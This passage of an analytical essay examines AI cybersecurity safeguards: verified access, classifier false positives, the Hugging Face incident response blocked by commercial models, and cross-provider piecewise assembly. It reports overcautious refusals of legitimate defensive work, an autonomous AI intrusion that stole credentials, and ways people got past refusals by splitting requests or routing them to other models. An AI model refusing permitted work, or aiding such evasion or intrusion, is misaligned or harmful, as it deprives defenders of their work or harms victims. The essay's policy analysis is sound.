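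FIN7's front company, Combi Security, had a website and skilled staff, so it might have met some of the verified-access requirements for a small testing firm. But it had no legitimate clients, so it would have had to invent a client reference or report. Anthropic tells applicants that evidence it can check independently speeds up a review, which makes sense because a criminal can forge a document more easily than an entry in someone else's register.

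Even a genuine record of security research can mislead. Anthropic's September report describes an extortionist who claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two of the companies that person had broken into and extorted. If the claim is true, the extortionist could have presented real evidence of responsible research.

Approved customers can also be riskier as a group than they look, because criminals have more to gain from relaxed blocks and so may be more likely to apply. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 customer in 10,000 is malicious but 1 applicant in 100 is. If the check admits 90% of honest applicants and only 5% of malicious ones, about 1 approved customer in 1,800 will be malicious. That is more than five times the rate among customers in general, even though the check rejects 95% of malicious applicants. It is therefore sensible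 to keep monitoring customers after approval.

Verification still has two advantages. It gives the provider a more stable identifier, because a banned person can't replace a passport as easily as an email address. Customers who misuse their access also risk losing a professional tool and facing legal consequences under their real names.

Verified access offers neither advantage when a person doesn't apply for it. Ordinary programming requires no verification, so someone who collects ordinary functions from an unverified account will never encounter the check. Verified access helps against piecewise assembly mainly indirectly, by letting providers block the rarer, riskier parts for unverified users with less disruption to legitimate work.

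Anthropic has also tried to avoid the problem by giving people the model's results instead of direct access to it. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), the company argues that direct access carries the most risk because a malicious user can try to steer the model. A security product can run the model in the background and return only a specific output, such as a suggested repair. Users then can't collect the components of a harmful program from the model, because they don't choose its task. This works for a vulnerability scanner but not for a coding agent, because customers pay for a coding agent to do the tasks they choose.

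### Honest users who get blocked

Blocking also hinders people doing routine work. In April 2026 Helton asked Claude Code for help with new configuration options for Git hooks, scripts that run automatically when programmers save or share changes to their code. The safeguards blocked the question as "violative cyber content". Helton applied for verification and received approval some days later.

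*Open models, open harnesses, open security* describes a similar experience when the team used Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex for a security review of its own open-source project. One tool stopped work early, and the other tried to switch to a less capable model.

When a request to Fable 5 is blocked, the system notifies the user and passes the request to the older Claude Opus 4.8. This is milder than a refusal, but the user loses the stronger model for the task. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Fable 5's Visible Fallback Is Live* cites early data from Anthropic showing that the classifier triggers a switch in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

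The figure includes both correct blocks and false alarms, but if misuse is rare, correct blocks can make up only a small part of it. If 5% of sessions were affected and 1 session in 10,000 were malicious, at least 499 of every 500 affected sessions would belong to users without malicious intent. The average also hides differences between users, since a security engineer may trigger the classifier every day and a novelist may never trigger it.

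Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company deliberately gave Fable 5 a much larger safety margin than any earlier model. Anthropic then added a stricter classifier after researchers at Amazon found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. The new classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

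It is doubtful that this change reduced misuse uplift, since Anthropic's own tests showed that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. However, Anthropic had reasons to act beyond the uplift from that one technique, because the US government had imposed export controls on Fable 5 after learning of the Amazon report.

Verified users get blocked too, and Anthropic warns them to expect some refusals of permitted work while it refines the safeguards. Its approval email, which Fintable (2026) reproduces, mentions a form for reporting mistakes. OpenAI has a support page that covers unexpected safety messages. These sources show that wrongful refusals happen, but not how often.

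### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 a refusal affected Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, while it was responding to an attack. An autonomous AI system had broken into part of the company's production systems, stolen login credentials and moved through several groups of servers over a weekend. OpenAI later said that several of its own models had driven the incident, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

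Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's own account of the incident, describes how its staff tried to use AI agents to reconstruct the attacker's actions from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked their requests, which contained large numbers of real attack commands and other malicious material. Hugging Face complained that these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

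The team switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, and ran it on its own computers. The team finished in hours what would normally have taken days, and the stolen credentials in the log never left the company's systems. The first disclosure did not name the models that had refused, but Fortune reports that Hugging Face later identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

A safeguard that relies on the content of requests can miss piecewise assembly, in which harmless-looking requests serve a malicious purpose. It can also flag legitimate work like this, where the material looked malicious but the purpose was to repair the damage.

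Fable's refusals were probably false alarms by Anthropic's published standard. In its list for Fable 5, the company classes log analysis, incident response and reverse engineering of malware as benign, and says that blocks on such work are likely to be false positives. By October, however, Anthropic was warning ordinary users that its classifiers might interrupt malware analysis, and advising affected professionals to apply for verification.

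Verification would help in a similar case only if the company had applied beforehand. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days, which is reasonable for planned work but slow during an attack that unfolds over a weekend. Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own equipment in advance, and added that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

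### Who should control the safeguards

In *The safety penalty*, Cisco Talos argues that safeguards designed for the general public slow defenders down, while attackers can choose models that do not refuse. Talos therefore wants each organisation to control its own safeguards, an aim it calls "operational sovereignty", but it still wants limits on what AI agents may do. In a later newsletter, Talos suggests that where safeguards are placed may matter even more than what they are, and that a security team should be able to suspend particular ones under authorised conditions.

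Talos presents four ways to do this:

- An organisation can run a model on its own hardware, which gives it the most control but requires scarce equipment and expertise.
- It can rent computers for a model of its choice, though shared systems may bring the provider's filters back.
- It can use a commercial model for most work and send refused requests to a less restricted one. The two models may interpret the same request differently.
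- Several organisations in one industry can pay for a shared model. They would have to agree on rules, and might all need it at once during a large attack.

Hugging Face's experience supports part of this argument, but Talos slightly overstates it. Talos says that switching to GLM-5.2 delayed the response. Hugging Face mentions the refusal but reports no delay, and it emphasises how fast the analysis was. Talos is right that Hugging Face was unusually well equipped to switch; a hospital or a school might have had no alternative ready.

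The argument is also stronger for defenders than for providers. An organisation knows whether its own staff are investigating an attack, so it can set limits to suit them. A provider has to offer the same arrangement to customers it does not know, and one of them may be a front company like Combi Security. The third option can also be used dishonestly, since the virology platform in Anthropic's September report used the same design to get around Claude's refusals.

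Anthropic's August announcement is in effect a different answer to the complaint, though it does not mention Talos. The company wants to reach more defenders through verification and products that return only finished results, while keeping control of direct access to its strongest models. This approach would have worked for Hugging Face if a suitable product had existed and Hugging Face had been willing to send it the log. It would not satisfy an organisation that objects to a supplier having the final say.

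The two approaches can coexist. Talos advises organisations to measure how often their models refuse legitimate work before choosing between them. Those measurements would also provide evidence that is missing from the debate. A company whose model rarely refuses legitimate work may need only verification, while one that handles malware constantly has better reason to run its own model.

### What one provider cannot control

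Each company's verification and monitoring cover only its own service, so someone can request each part from a different provider. For some tasks, one model can easily replace another. When Anthropic ran tests after the Amazon report, every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and models from two other developers, could produce the one attack demonstration that Fable 5 had written.

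Stolen credentials are another gap, though the new rules on API keys should reduce the damage. In one of Anthropic's cases, a thief used a stolen key for about three weeks. A seven-day expiry would have ended that access sooner, unless the thief could obtain a new key. However, these rules apply only to verified customers, and attackers can also get harmless-looking parts through ordinary accounts.

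Providers cannot ban people from models that run on their own computers. Talos says that GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 are widely available and have far fewer restrictions than leading American services, and that people can remove the safety training from other models. It also says that after providers banned state-sponsored groups, the groups moved to such models. The open availability of these models also allowed Hugging Face to finish its investigation.

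### Customer identification and shared reporting

"Know your customer" rules require banks to identify their clients. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, recommended similar rules for companies that rent out the large amounts of computing power needed to train advanced models. Assembling harmful software piece by piece takes very little computing power, so rules aimed at it would have to cover ordinary users of coding tools.

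The export controls on Fable 5 show why a provider might want to know its customers better. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, and general access to Fable 5 did not return until 1 July. With verified identities, it could have kept serving some customers.

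The same episode shows that a system that identifies criminals can also exclude people for their nationality. Universal identity checks would burden students and hobbyists who only want help with code. They would also create a large store of identity documents and end anonymous use for people with good reasons to want it, such as dissidents. Determined criminals could rent or steal identities, or use a downloadable model. Anthropic and OpenAI now require identification only for high-risk work, which avoids most of these problems but leaves ordinary requests unchecked.

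Shared reporting could help deal with offenders who move between providers. Anthropic has promised to notify the US government of significant misuse patterns and to give it threat reports before publication. It is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for jailbreak severity, and it wants common rules for all leading developers to eventually become law. The severity scale would help little against piecewise assembly, which may involve no jailbreak.

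Companies can exchange details of banned accounts and known malicious tools with relatively little harm to honest users, provided they correct mistakes, because a wrong entry in a shared list could lock someone out of every major service. Sharing these details helps against repeat offenders who change providers. But to catch someone who requested one ordinary part from each of three companies, the companies would have to compare records of customers none of them suspected, nearly all of whom would be honest.
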